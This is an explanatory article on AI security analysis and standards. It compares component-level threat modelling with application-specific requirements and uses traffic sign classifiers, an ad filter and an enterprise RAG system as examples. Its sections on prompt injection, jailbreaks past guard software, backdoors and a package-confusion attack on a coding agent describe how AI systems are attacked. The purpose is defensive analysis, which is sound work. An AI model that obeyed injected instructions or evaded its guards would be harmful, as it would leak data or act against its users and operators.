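# Component-level security analysis of AI and application-specific security standards

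## AI components, security standards and the two starting points

AI security is the protection of systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) against people who try to make them fail, steal from them or turn them against their users. Much of it is ordinary computer security, since AI products run on servers that have the usual software bugs and password weaknesses. Machine learning adds further weaknesses because developers create a *model* by feeding data to a training procedure, which adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's outputs are mostly right, rather than by writing its decision rules line by line. An attacker can target the data, the numbers or the inputs that the finished model receives. Engineers and regulators have approached the defence from two starting points. Some analyse the technology itself and write requirements that should hold wherever anyone uses it. Others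 begin with one application, such as traffic sign recognition or credit scoring, and write requirements for that.

The choice of starting point matters even when assessing the security of something as simple as an image classifier, a model that receives a picture and returns a label. Suppose a company builds the same classifier into three products: a photo album, where it sorts holiday pictures; a social network, where it filters out banned images; and a car, where it reads road signs.

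Probably no one would bother to fool the album into putting a cat in the folder for dogs. The owner would mind far more if a stranger got hold of the pictures.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a harasser who wants to get a compromising image of a particular person past a content filter. The image must still clearly show that person, but the harasser can visibly crop or distort it because nobody is comparing it with an original.

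Researchers studying self-driving cars often imagine a vandal who alters a stop sign so subtly that only the classifier misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this takes effort and expertise and may not work on the car's actual model, whereas anyone can knock the sign over. Wind can also knock signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The subtle attack may still be worth studying. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) explains that researchers test content filters because real adversaries exist, but may test a car against hostile inputs just to learn how it behaves in the worst case, even if they expect no attacker.

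In all three products, a change to the picture can change the classifier's label, but the people who might exploit this weakness, their methods and the damage differ. Other threats are common to all three. If an intruder replaces the model file with a doctored one, the album, the filter and the car all go wrong, and protecting that file from tampering helps each of them.

### Security properties, threat models and attacks

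Security engineers usually define security by three properties. *Confidentiality* means only entitled people can read something. *Integrity* means nobody can alter it, or its behaviour, without permission. *Availability* means it works when its users need it. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, sorts attacks on AI by these properties and calls this the narrow sense of AI cybersecurity. A broader sense also includes data quality, explainability, human oversight and other aspects of trustworthiness. The two senses overlap. For example, a person who watches a system for ordinary faults may also be the first to notice an attack.

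These properties mean little without a description of the attacker. A *threat model* states what needs protection, from whom, and what the attacker can do. According to Gilmer and colleagues, it has to specify whether the attacker wants one particular error or any error, and whether the attacker knows the inside of the model (a *white-box* attack) or sees only its answers (a *black-box* attack). It also has to specify whether the attacker can make only tiny changes to a given picture, use any picture that still shows a given person, or submit any input at all. It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Attackers design an *adaptive attack* with knowledge of the defence, and defences that withstand older attacks often fail against adaptive ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute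 of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites one team that used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences.

Once engineers have a threat model, they can estimate risk. CyBOK's *Risk Management & Governance* (2021), a chapter of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, names four elements common to most risk assessment methods. A *vulnerability* is something open to attack or misuse, and a *threat* is a person, event or action that can exploit it. *Likelihood* and *impact* have their everyday meanings. In the classifier example, the vulnerability is in the model, and the impact comes from the product around it. Likelihood depends on both, since the model affects how hard the attack is and the product affects whether anyone has a motive to attempt it.

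An *evasion attack* changes an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Researchers have stuck black and white stickers on road signs and made a sign classifier misread them. In the laboratory the attacker usually solves an optimisation problem. Given a picture *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible, while the size of δ stays below a limit ε:

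$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| < \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y)$$

The researcher has to choose the limit ε, which represents how much an attacker can change an input without being noticed. Real attackers may not use mathematical methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake web pages that collect passwords. Its researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. Attackers had made them with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

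A *poisoning attack* tampers with training data or a model so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. They could attempt this because the filter kept learning from new mail. A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning that is harder to detect. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data, and the model works normally until an input carries the pattern. For example, a model might classify a stop sign with a certain yellow sticker as a speed limit sign but classify every other stop sign correctly, so ordinary accuracy tests would show nothing wrong.

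Attackers can also steal a model or the data behind it, either by breaking in and copying the files or by using information that leaks through the model's answers. In *model extraction*, the attacker sends many queries to an online service and uses the answers to build a model that does nearly the same job. The copy has commercial value, and the attacker can practise evasion on it in private. In *membership inference*, the attacker uses the model's response to a person's record to estimate whether that record was in the training set. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in it reveals their diagnosis.

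Language models brought a further attack, *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in text that a model reads so that it follows them instead of its user's. For example, if an assistant built into an email program reads incoming mail, an attacker can send a message telling it to forward certain emails to an outside address, and the assistant may do so. The attack works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks like the email example *indirect* prompt injection. They call the attack *direct* when the user writes the hostile instructions, usually to get around the developer's limits.

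Finally, an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service can send inputs designed to make the model compute for as long as possible. Bezombes and colleagues call these inputs sponge examples and list them as a threat to availability.

No model is vulnerable to every attack on this list. An image classifier doesn't follow written instructions, so prompt injection doesn't apply to it. Sven Herpig's *Attack Surface of Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that learns only after its release, which has no earlier training data to poison. An analyst can therefore rule out some attacks from the technology alone, before considering how the model is used.

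### Standards and the bodies that write them

A security standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, test methods or vocabulary for others to use. A requirement might be that the developer records where each training dataset came from, or that only named staff can replace a deployed model.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop international standards for information technology through a joint committee, which has one subcommittee for security and another for AI. Europe has three standards bodies. Two of them, CEN and CENELEC, are the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. They run one joint group on cybersecurity and another on AI, and standing agreements let them adopt ISO and IEC standards as European ones. The third, the European Telecommunications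 Standards Institute (ETSI), has a technical committee for securing AI. According to the committee's home page, *TC SAI*, ETSI announced in January 2026 EN 304 223, a standard with baseline requirements for AI models and systems.

NIST, a US government agency, does research and publishes frameworks and taxonomies that organisations outside the government also use. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* is a free online guide written by a community of volunteer software security practitioners. The community has also contributed about 70 pages to each of two draft AI security standards, one from ISO/IEC and one European.

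A standard is voluntary unless something else makes it binding. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, state that their taxonomy sets no legal requirement. A customer can make a standard binding by writing it into a contract, and a legislature can do so by naming it in a statute. The European Union usually states in law what a product must achieve in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards bodies, as it does in its AI Act. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard written to supply that detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

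*Conformity assessment* is the process of checking whether a product or system meets a standard or a legal requirement. The assessor, who may work for the manufacturer or for an independent body, compares evidence such as test reports, design documents and inspection results with the text of each requirement. Requirements therefore have to be specific enough to check. "The model shall be robust" is too vague unless the requirement also specifies a set of attacks, a limit on the attacker, and a passing score.

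It is hard to set a pass mark in rules written without a particular use in mind. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks and defences in detail for AI in general, but they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. Passing the check can also become the goal. CyBOK warns of "tick-box" risk assessment, in which an organisation works towards compliance and gains a false sense of security while remaining exposed.

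### Two approaches, three distinctions

An *AI component* is a part of an AI system that engineers can analyse separately, such as a model, a dataset or an input filter. The *AI system* is the whole deployed product or service, including its AI components, ordinary software and hardware, and the people who run it. The *use case*, or application, is what the system does, for whom and in what setting.

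*Technology-centric analysis* starts from AI components and the attacks on them, whatever the use case. It leads naturally to a *baseline*, a minimum set of security requirements for every system in scope. This approach suits a supplier who sells a classifier to hundreds of customers and never learns how most of them use it. An *application-specific standard* contains requirements for one use case or a narrow class of them. For a car that recognises road signs, for example, it can cover which signs the car must recognise, in what weather, and what the car should do when a sign is missing. An *overlay* lies between the two and is a general set of security controls tailored to a kind of system or use case.

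Discussions of the two approaches tend to conflate the direction of the analysis, the unit an assessor judges, and the scope of the rule.

An analyst can start from a system's components or from the harms it must avoid. CyBOK takes this distinction from guidance by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which calls the two approaches *component-driven* (bottom up) and *system-driven* (top down). A component-driven analyst lists the hardware, software, data and staff, and works out what could happen to each. A system-driven analyst first identifies what the system is for and what it must never do, then traces how its parts could cause those failures. The component-driven approach suits simpler systems whose connections are well understood. The system-driven approach takes more effort, but it can find breaches that arise from interactions among many parts, with no single point of failure,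 and it can begin before the physical design is settled.

CyBOK treats the two starting points as complementary, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC kept both when it later revised its guidance. The term "top-down" can be ambiguous, because *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) uses it for an analysis that starts from a known attack on a product rather than from a harm.

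An assessor can judge a component, a system or an organisation, and a good result for one does not carry over to another. A classifier that does poorly on altered images may be tolerable in a car that also uses a map and slows down at every junction, while one that does well may still fail in a content filter that lets an attacker upload a thousand variants of the same image. The OWASP guide states that "The model is not the system" and warns that findings about a model do not automatically apply to the application, tools or deployment around it. ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security, applies to organisations, and Bezombes and colleagues note that compliance with it does not assess any particular system.

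A *horizontal standard* applies across sectors and use cases, while a *vertical standard* applies to one sector or product type. *Cyber Resilience Act*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement about standards for the EU's digital-product cybersecurity law of the same name, calls horizontal standards product-agnostic and vertical standards product-specific. The European Commission asked for both in its draft request for those standards. Horizontal standards were to provide a common framework, method and vocabulary, on which the standards bodies could build requirements for particular products. The distinction is a matter of degree, since a standard for all road vehicles is vertical compared with one that also covers hospitals, but fairly horizontal compared with one that covers only sign readers.

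Horizontal standards do not always come from a component-up analysis and cover components, nor do vertical standards always start from harms and cover systems. ISO/IEC 27001 is about as horizontal as a standard can be, and the unit it covers is the organisation. ISO/IEC 27019 is vertical, because it gives security controls for energy utilities, but it also covers how an organisation runs its security.

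In a second example, engineers at a carmaker list the sign reader's components, notice that an outside firm supplies the training pictures, and worry about a backdoor. Working up from that component, they write a rule for a single use, requiring suppliers of traffic sign data to document where every picture came from. Now suppose that a hospital, a bank and the same carmaker each start with the outcomes they fear most, and each finds that an intruder could cause them by replacing a model. Working down from those harms, the three could agree on a horizontal rule, one for all AI systems, that only authorised staff may replace a model in service.

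The distinctions matter because an objection to one thing can be mistaken for an objection to another. The complaint that tests of isolated models miss the real danger is a fair objection to the unit being tested, but it does not show that horizontal standards are useless. A horizontal standard can require every developer to test the complete system and to identify its intended use and the harms that might follow from that use. The text of such a standard would be the same for every product, but the protection would come from what each developer did about a particular use.

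### Which measures depend on the use?

It helps to ask which individual measures reduce harm in every use and which do so only once the use is known, regardless of how the documents containing them are labelled. Researchers can answer this case by case by applying a measure to several different products without adjusting it, letting attackers adapt to it, and comparing how often the attackers succeed, how much damage they do, and how much the measure burdens the people who rely on the product.

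Restricting who can replace the model file looks like a good candidate for the first group. It takes about the same effort for the album, the filter and the car, and hinders the same intruder in each. *Adversarial training*, in which developers add manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data, is harder to place. It makes the model harder to fool but, according to Vassilev and colleagues, usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The operator of a content filter under constant attack might accept the lower accuracy. For the car, Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny hostile changes but does worse on ordinary, unaltered signs.

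Other measures are general but need a number that depends on the application. Vassilev and colleagues report that, with recent methods, an attacker who sees only a model's answers typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries to find a successful evasion, so limiting queries should help. A social network could limit each account to a few hundred uploads a day and few honest users would notice, but a car that classifies thirty camera frames a second would reach that limit in well under a minute.

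## How a component-level analysis is done

Before anyone can choose a query limit or any other measure, an analyst has to work out which parts of the system an attacker can reach and what the attacker could do there. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel published a procedure for this in 2025. They call AI components *assets* and their method *asset-centric*. They designed it for developers who assemble products from other people's datasets, models and software and often can't see how the suppliers made them.

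### Eight types of asset

The method sorts assets into eight types. One of the paper's examples, a filter that decides which advertisements may appear online, has all of them. The *inputs* are the ads that customers submit, and the *outputs* are the filter's decisions. *Output details*, such as a confidence score, form a separate type because many attacks need them. Developers trained the filter on a *dataset* of labelled ads. Training determined the *model parameters*, the numbers inside the model, while the developers chose the *hyperparameters*, such as the model's size and how fast it learns. The last two types come from testing and are the *validation or monitoring criteria*, which the filter has to meet, and the *validation or monitoring results*. The results need protection too, because a list of ads that the filter gets wrong would help an attacker.

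Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* divides AI systems differently, using a grid for planning defences that also has eight classes of asset. Training data and the model appear in both schemes, but Zeltser's also includes AI-generated code and the identities of AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. When the Intel paper later analyses a coding agent, it has to add the agent's credentials and the environment in which it runs commands, because neither fits any of the paper's eight types.

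### Nine capabilities

For each asset, the analyst asks what an attacker could do to it. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are too coarse to describe this. For example, if someone posts a doctored picture online and a developer later copies it into a training set, the set loses its integrity, but the attacker can't read or alter any other picture in it. The method therefore splits confidentiality and integrity into four capabilities each and leaves availability as it is.

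| Property | Capability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Inspect | Read the whole asset |
| Confidentiality | Partially inspect | Read some of it |
| Confidentiality | Indirectly inspect | Infer something about it, for example from response times |
| Confidentiality | Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it |
| Integrity | Make arbitrary changes | Change any part of it |
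| Integrity | Make limited changes | Change some of it, or change it only in ways that nobody will notice |
| Integrity | Influence | Affect it indirectly, usually through a related asset |
| Integrity | Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it |
| Availability | Withhold | Stop others from using it |

*Contribute* matters much more for AI than for ordinary software because AI systems take in so much material from strangers. An attacker needs no more than this for prompt injection and some poisoning attacks.

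The analysis assumes that a stronger capability includes weaker ones, so an attacker who can change anything in a dataset can also read it, add to it or delete it. This assumption is deliberately too broad, so that the analyst starts with every implied capability on the list and has to justify removing any of them.

Capabilities usually weaken as they pass from one asset to another. In the paper's example, a dataset *D* has two parts, *D*₁ from a source that the attacker controls and *D*₂ from a trusted source. People look at the pictures while labelling them, so the attacker can make only limited changes to *D*₁. The attacker has no access to *D*₂, and so can only contribute to *D* as a whole. Training weakens the attacker's control further. Even someone who could rewrite the entire dataset would only influence the model, since the training procedure turns the data into parameters. Similarly,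 someone who writes the whole input to a model can only influence its output.

Information also leaks along these links. Developers don't normally ship the training data with a model, but the model memorises some of it, so people who study the model's behaviour can indirectly inspect the dataset.

An attacker's options also depend on the stage of development. Training software only needs to read the dataset, so a developer can deny it write access. An attacker who compromises that software then can't alter the stored pictures, but may still be able to alter the copies in use. Many developers run a program that crops or recolours pictures just before training, and a compromised version could add a backdoor pattern. Developers rarely save or review these temporary copies, so the attacker wouldn't have to make the pattern subtle.

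### Matching capabilities to attacks

The analyst goes through the product stage by stage, from data collection to deployment, and records every capability that a vulnerability could give an attacker. The authors call this record the *adversary footprint*. A separate knowledge base lists known attacks and the minimum capabilities that each one requires. If *F* is the footprint and *R(t)* is the set of requirements for attack *t*, the attack is possible when

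$$\forall r \in R(t)\ \ \exists c \in F : c \text{ satisfies } r$$

The footprint has to contain a capability that meets each requirement, either directly or because a stronger capability implies it. The authors have written software that automates this comparison.

To use a backdoor in the ad filter, an attacker must contribute to the training data, so that some harmless ads carry a secret pattern, and later make limited changes to an input, by putting the same pattern on a banned ad. Someone who does the first but can't afford ad space can't use the backdoor. If the company retrains the filter on ads that customers have submitted, a customer may be able to do both without breaking into anything.

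The shared vocabulary also lets specialists divide the work. A hardware engineer may know that a fault would let an attacker briefly alter the model's parameters, but not know what an evasion attack is. The engineer records the capability, and the knowledge base links it to the attack. The fix can be in a different component from the vulnerability. If a model might have a backdoor, a developer could compare its answers with those of a second model or, in a car, with readings from a laser sensor, instead of retraining the model.

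Components from outside suppliers are harder to analyze because the analyst can't inspect the supplier's development process for vulnerabilities. The analyst instead records an assumption in the same form as any other entry, with the asset, the capability that an attacker may already have gained over it, and a justification. For example, the developer of the ad filter might assume that strangers could have contributed to a purchased model's training data, since the supplier collected it from the web, but that nobody outside the supplier could have changed the finished parameters.

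An analyst can justify an assumption about a component in several ways, including by citing records of its history, its supplier's reputation, or its wide use and study by others. A complete history can rule out particular opportunities for tampering, but a supplier's reputation is weak evidence against a backdoor that the supplier never noticed. Even a weakly supported assumption is better written down than left unstated, because a colleague can then challenge it.

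### The Enterprise RAG case study

The paper's main worked example is Enterprise RAG, a design for a system that answers employees' questions from company documents. RAG stands for *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches the documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt before the language model answers.

The system takes in documents, emails, chat messages and technical databases. An *embedding model* converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a *vector database* stores the results. When an employee logs in and asks a question, the system retrieves the closest passages, sorts them by relevance and passes them to the language model. Guard software checks the text before the system assembles the prompt and again after the model answers.

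Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list seven assets in this system: the source documents, the embedding model, the vector database, the language model, the data used to adapt it to the company, the employees' questions, and the answers. For each asset, they consider what an attacker might do. An attacker with read access to the vector database could extract the numerical representations of the stored passages, and one with write access could plant false material.

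They then look for places where an attacker might gain such capabilities and find three candidates. Bypassing the login would expose the gateway between the user interface and the internal services, a failure of the database's access controls would expose the database, and the guard might not detect a hostile prompt.

Finally, the analysts match these against attacks. In a *jailbreak*, a user words a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. The attacker needs to write the request, get it past the guard and receive the unfiltered answer. The analysts conclude that the documents and the database are well protected but that a clever prompt might get past the guard, so they recommend working on the guard rather than adding controls everywhere.

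This shows how the procedure runs, but it's weak evidence that the procedure works, because the paper reports no attacks on a running system and no comparison with a team using a different method. An experienced reviewer would probably have suspected the prompt filter anyway. The paper also departs from its own vocabulary in this part by describing capabilities as "read", "write" and "execute", although "execute" isn't one of the nine.

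The rules are more useful for tracing a less obvious route. Suppose the company indexes incoming email. A stranger who sends a message controls all of its text, and so can contribute to the vector database. If an employee's question later retrieves that message, the stranger contributes to the prompt and influences the answer. This is indirect prompt injection, and the stranger can do it without logging in. Strong access controls on the database wouldn't help, because the company itself put the message there. Protection would have to come from the guard or other defences against prompt injection.

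### Bottom-up analysis still looks at the product

The analyst needs to know a good deal about the product, even though the method is described as bottom-up. For example, the email attack depends on whether the company indexes email, and the backdoor depends on who can buy an ad.

The coding agent in the same paper writes programs in Rust, edits the list of outside packages a program needs, and runs the command that downloads them. An attacker could publish a malicious package on the public registry under the same name as one of the company's internal packages. If the agent adds that name to the list without specifying the company's private registry, the command may download the attacker's version. One suggested remedy is to require a person's approval whenever the agent changes the list. An analyst who studied only the language model would miss this attack, because it depends on what the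 agent has permission to do.

A component-level analysis can account for how a product is used. This one covers the product's functions, connections and permissions, which all partly belong to the use case. It covers the consequences of failure much less fully.

### Starting from known attacks

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast their approach with frameworks they call "top-down", meaning that the analysis starts from a known attack. Their main example is ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups attackers' *techniques* under *tactics*, which are the attacker's aims at different stages, such as reconnaissance at the start or data theft towards the end. A defender goes through the steps of an attack and looks for a weakness in the product that would permit each one.

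MITRE (2026) used ATLAS in this way to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks without continuous supervision. The team matched the behaviour it saw to ATLAS entries, drew the sequence of steps, and picked out "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, which a defender can address first.

The Intel paper objects that the defender has to re-examine the product for every new attack and see inside parts that belong to suppliers. New attacks arrive quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the ATLAS catalogue in September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one phase of a project with outside companies, which finished with the April 2026 updates, helped to expand or revise the catalogue with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The two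 counts may overlap, but MITRE now publishes updates every month.

The asset-centric method handles this problem better but doesn't eliminate it. Once analysts have a product's footprint, they can compare it with a new attack without re-analysing the product. But someone still has to discover the attack, break it down into requirements and add it to the knowledge base before the software can match it. Analysts who adopt the Intel method therefore still depend on catalogues like ATLAS. The method's authors acknowledge this and recommend using both approaches together. They also describe theirs as the first bottom-up approach to threat modelling for AI, which seems overstated, given that *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) appeared the year before.

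### Analysis with no product at all

Some analyses are entirely generic. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the type of AI, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The AI is either *predictive*, such as a classifier, or *generative*, such as a language model.

For predictive AI, the taxonomy has six entries for attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model, the inputs it receives after training, or the source code, or may only be able to send the model queries. The sixth entry is whether the attacker can also choose the labels on the training examples. Vassilev and colleagues connect each attack to the capabilities it needs. A backdoor, for example, usually needs control over some training data and some later inputs, as in the Intel paper. An attack that makes the model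 waste computing time needs only queries. All of this applies whether the model handles pictures, text or sound.

Each attack in the taxonomy has a code that other documents can cite, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, and NIST's overlays build on the taxonomy. Unlike the Intel method, the taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit machine learning and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. A developer who worked only from this list could overlook the risk of an intruder copying the model from a badly protected server.

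The taxonomy also goes out of date quickly. It came out in March 2025, and in November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. The draft is open for public comment until December 18.

In *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, Herpig (2019) draws a different kind of generic map, based on who controls each place where an attack can happen. The defender can install security measures in the training and deployment environments, but not in the outside world, which includes street signs and other companies' datasets.

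Some parts of the map apply only to certain models, as two of Herpig's examples show. The first is a model that recognizes stop signs and is trained before it is installed in a car. An attacker can tamper with the training pictures, their labels, the model, the camera, the brakes or the signs. Tampering during training could affect every car that uses the model, while damage to a camera affects only one car.

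The second is a network monitor that, once a customer installs it, learns what normal traffic looks like. An attacker can switch on more of the customer's computers each Saturday at 4 a.m. until the monitor treats the activity as normal. The analyst only has to know when the model learns and where its data comes from to tell which of the two sets of attacks applies.

### What reuse saves

The economic argument for generic work is that analysts can do it once and share it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues say their knowledge base works for any product, because the requirements of an attack don't change. They say assumptions about a purchased component also carry over to other products, because those assumptions concern how the supplier made it. Their footprint is specific to one product, although its developers can reuse it when new attacks appear.

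The following calculation is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company sells 20 products that contain the same five components. It takes four working days to analyse a component and three to check how a product uses them. If the company analyses every product from scratch, the work takes

$$20 \times (5 \times 4 + 3) = 460 \text{ days.}$$

If it analyses the five components once and then makes 20 short application checks, the work takes

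$$5 \times 4 + 20 \times 3 = 80 \text{ days.}$$

The saving depends on the components being the same across products. If each product team retrains one of the five components on its own data, analysts have to examine that component 20 times, and the total rises from 80 days to 156. The proportion saved also depends on how short the application checks are. If each takes 15 days, sharing still saves 380 days, but the total only falls from 700 days to 320, of which 300 are spent on the application checks.

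Mistakes in a shared analysis affect every product that relies on it. If the analysts miss a backdoor in a component, they miss it in all 20 products, though a later correction helps all 20. The analysis also has to be kept up to date. Under the Intel paper's approach, people can reuse an assumption only while its justification is current, which according to the paper should be easier to check than to establish from scratch. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on extending Gödel's logic to AI, as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A company that took this advice would have to budget for repeated work on the components, but could still share that work among its products.

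### What the application check has to add

The component analysis leaves out three important things, one of which is the harm. The Intel paper's summary of a backdoor attack lists the impact as influence over the classifier's output when the input carries the pattern. That influence could put extremist propaganda in front of millions of people if the classifier is the ad filter, but would put a picture in the wrong folder if it sorts a photo album. The authors acknowledge that two products can share a component and the assumptions about it but differ in potential impact.

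The likely attacker also depends on the application. Herpig expects a criminal to hold the deployed system to ransom, a rival company to steal the model and perhaps its training data, and a military unit to alter what an autonomous weapon sees so that it misses its target. These attackers would target different components, so a defender with a limited budget needs to know which attackers to expect. For this reason, Herpig recommends considering security one domain at a time, even though Herpig's own map covers all machine learning.

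The third is the tolerable error rate. The Intel method's matching step gives a yes or a no, so an attack that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts gets the same answer as one that succeeds every time. ATLAS helps a little because it marks how much evidence there is for each technique and separates those that researchers have only shown to be feasible. But it doesn't show how often a technique would work on a particular product, or what rate would be too high. A website's operators might accept one banned ad in a thousand if their moderators answer complaints within the hour, but engineers setting a limit for a car's sign reader would have to start from what the car does after a misreading.

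## How application-specific requirements are written and tested

Engineers who write requirements for one application first describe its intended use and the harm that a wrong output could do. For example, a wrong speed limit on a dashboard may mislead the driver, while the same error in a car that adjusts its own speed can make the car brake or accelerate. The engineers then build a threat model around the people who might want to cause that harm. From the intended use, the harm and the threat model, they derive a requirement, a threshold for passing it and a test.

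A traffic sign assistant reads signs with a camera and shows them to the driver. If it shows the wrong speed limit, a driver who trusts it may go too fast. According to *Automated driving as an AI application area*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), an attacker could cause this by altering what the model sees, planting mislabelled pictures in its training data, or projecting a fake sign onto a building. For altered signs, engineers could specify which kinds of changes the model must tolerate, set a maximum error rate and test the model on altered pictures. These measures would not help with a projected sign, which the model may read correctly. For that attack, the BSI wants the system to use context, so engineers would need a different requirement and a test in a realistic scene.

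The engineers also have to decide which attackers to take seriously. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes grading security research on four levels, from theoretical work with no particular application to vulnerabilities exploited in practice. The heise online news article *BSI* covers the BSI's 2025 review of vehicle security, which examined 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents. Of the 59 that the BSI classified by origin, 46 came from security analyses or research. Criminal exploitation was still rare. These figures cover vehicle computing in general, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks the AI.

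### What the vehicle standards say about attacks on AI

To get *type approval*, the official approval of a vehicle model, carmakers must already comply with UN Regulation 155, which requires a cyber security management system, an organised process for finding and handling security risks. ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard released in 2021, contains requirements relevant to the regulation. It also supports setting up such a system, according to *Automotive Cyber Security*, a position paper from the German car industry association VDA.

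Regulation 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 give little help with a sign classifier. *Towards Secure AI Systems*, a BSI presentation (von Twickel, 2023), describes the first as focused on organisational processes and the second as focused on classifying security activities, and lists both among rules that largely lack AI-specific features. A carmaker could still include evasion attacks in its own risk assessment, but an assessor would have to look elsewhere to find out which attack to run, how strong to make it and what score to accept.

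ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in vehicles, but its subject is safety. Von Twickel, writing while it was still in development, says it concentrates on risk factors that affect the performance of AI-based systems. Rain and an attacker can both cause a model to produce the same wrong label, so some of the safety work also applies to security. But an attacker looks for the conditions in which the model fails.

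In March 2025 the UK, also speaking for Germany, proposed a new group on AI at the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these regulations, the argument for the group is that approval authorities have no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI, and that AI rules written for all industries may not suit the car industry.

### The BSI and ZF audit

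In 2022 the BSI and the car supplier ZF, working with the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, tried to write the missing requirements. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, describes how the team extracted what was relevant to AI from existing safety and security standards and added what was missing. The team produced 50 requirements, some for the whole vehicle system and others for the AI inside it. They cover performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation, but not privacy or fairness.

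The requirements were generic, at least within transport. The team linked them to specific uses through the risk levels in ISO 26262, a standard on the functional safety of road vehicles. The levels run from A (lowest) to D and depend on how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how badly it could injure them. An auditor finds the level of the vehicle function, then selects the requirements that the catalogue highly recommends for that level.

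To try this out, the team compared ten driving functions. It wanted one that was relevant to safety, realistic to attack, simple and cheap to build, and shared features with the others. It ruled out route planning first, because it had no direct safety relevance and an attack on its AI seemed unrealistic. It also ruled out driver monitoring and the prediction of other road users' behaviour, which looked too hard to attack, and collision avoidance, lane changing, adaptive cruise control and map-based localisation, which needed larger models and had less suitable data. That left lane keeping, the detection of road users and the traffic sign assistant.

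The team chose the sign assistant because it was the simplest, although it had the lowest safety relevance of the three. That was sensible for a first trial with limited resources, but the trial provides less evidence about functions whose failure would do the most damage. On its own, the assistant only informs the driver. The auditors assumed that it might reach risk level A if its output also helped regulate the car's speed, and they selected requirements for that level.

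The audit used ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, trained on a public collection of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on ordinary pictures. The audit didn't include the detector that would normally find the sign in the camera image and cut it out, or a physical camera or car. It therefore tested a component, and was application-specific through its choice of requirements and the numbers attached to them.

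### A requirement that needed a number

For each requirement, the auditors chose and justified any parameters, described the procedure, and gave a verdict of pass or fail. Requirement 7 reads, "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." This can't be tested as written, so the auditors had to decide how to measure performance, what counted as a worst case, and how much error to allow. They chose accuracy above 90% in heavy rain, reasoning that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90% would still make the assistant reliable enough.

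One test ran the classifier on 2,580 photographs of signs with rain added by software. The classifier got 2,031 right (78.72%), which was too few to pass.

A second version of the test replaced the rain with *projected gradient descent*, an evasion attack that searches in small steps for the most damaging change. The classifier got only 552 of the 2,580 answers right (21.40%), so it failed again, by a much wider margin.

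High accuracy on clean pictures gave almost no protection against the attack, but this result doesn't measure how often a car on the road would misread a sign. The attack uses the model's internals and changes the digital picture directly, whereas a sticker on a real sign has to work despite changes in distance, lighting and camera position. The limit on the changes was 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the limit applied to each pixel, as is common, the attacker could shift every pixel by almost a third of its range, which a person would probably notice. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks the larger threat and more important to test.

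The 90% bar is also weaker evidence than it looks. The team offers it only as an example and says that a real product would need a justification from experts in the field. An example with invented numbers shows what such a justification might involve. Suppose the assistant controls the car's speed and passes *n* signs an hour. The map or the driver catches most of its mistakes, and a fraction *m* gets through. If engineers tolerate *h* uncaught mistakes an hour, the misreading rate *p* has to satisfy

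$$p \leq \frac{h}{n \times m}$$

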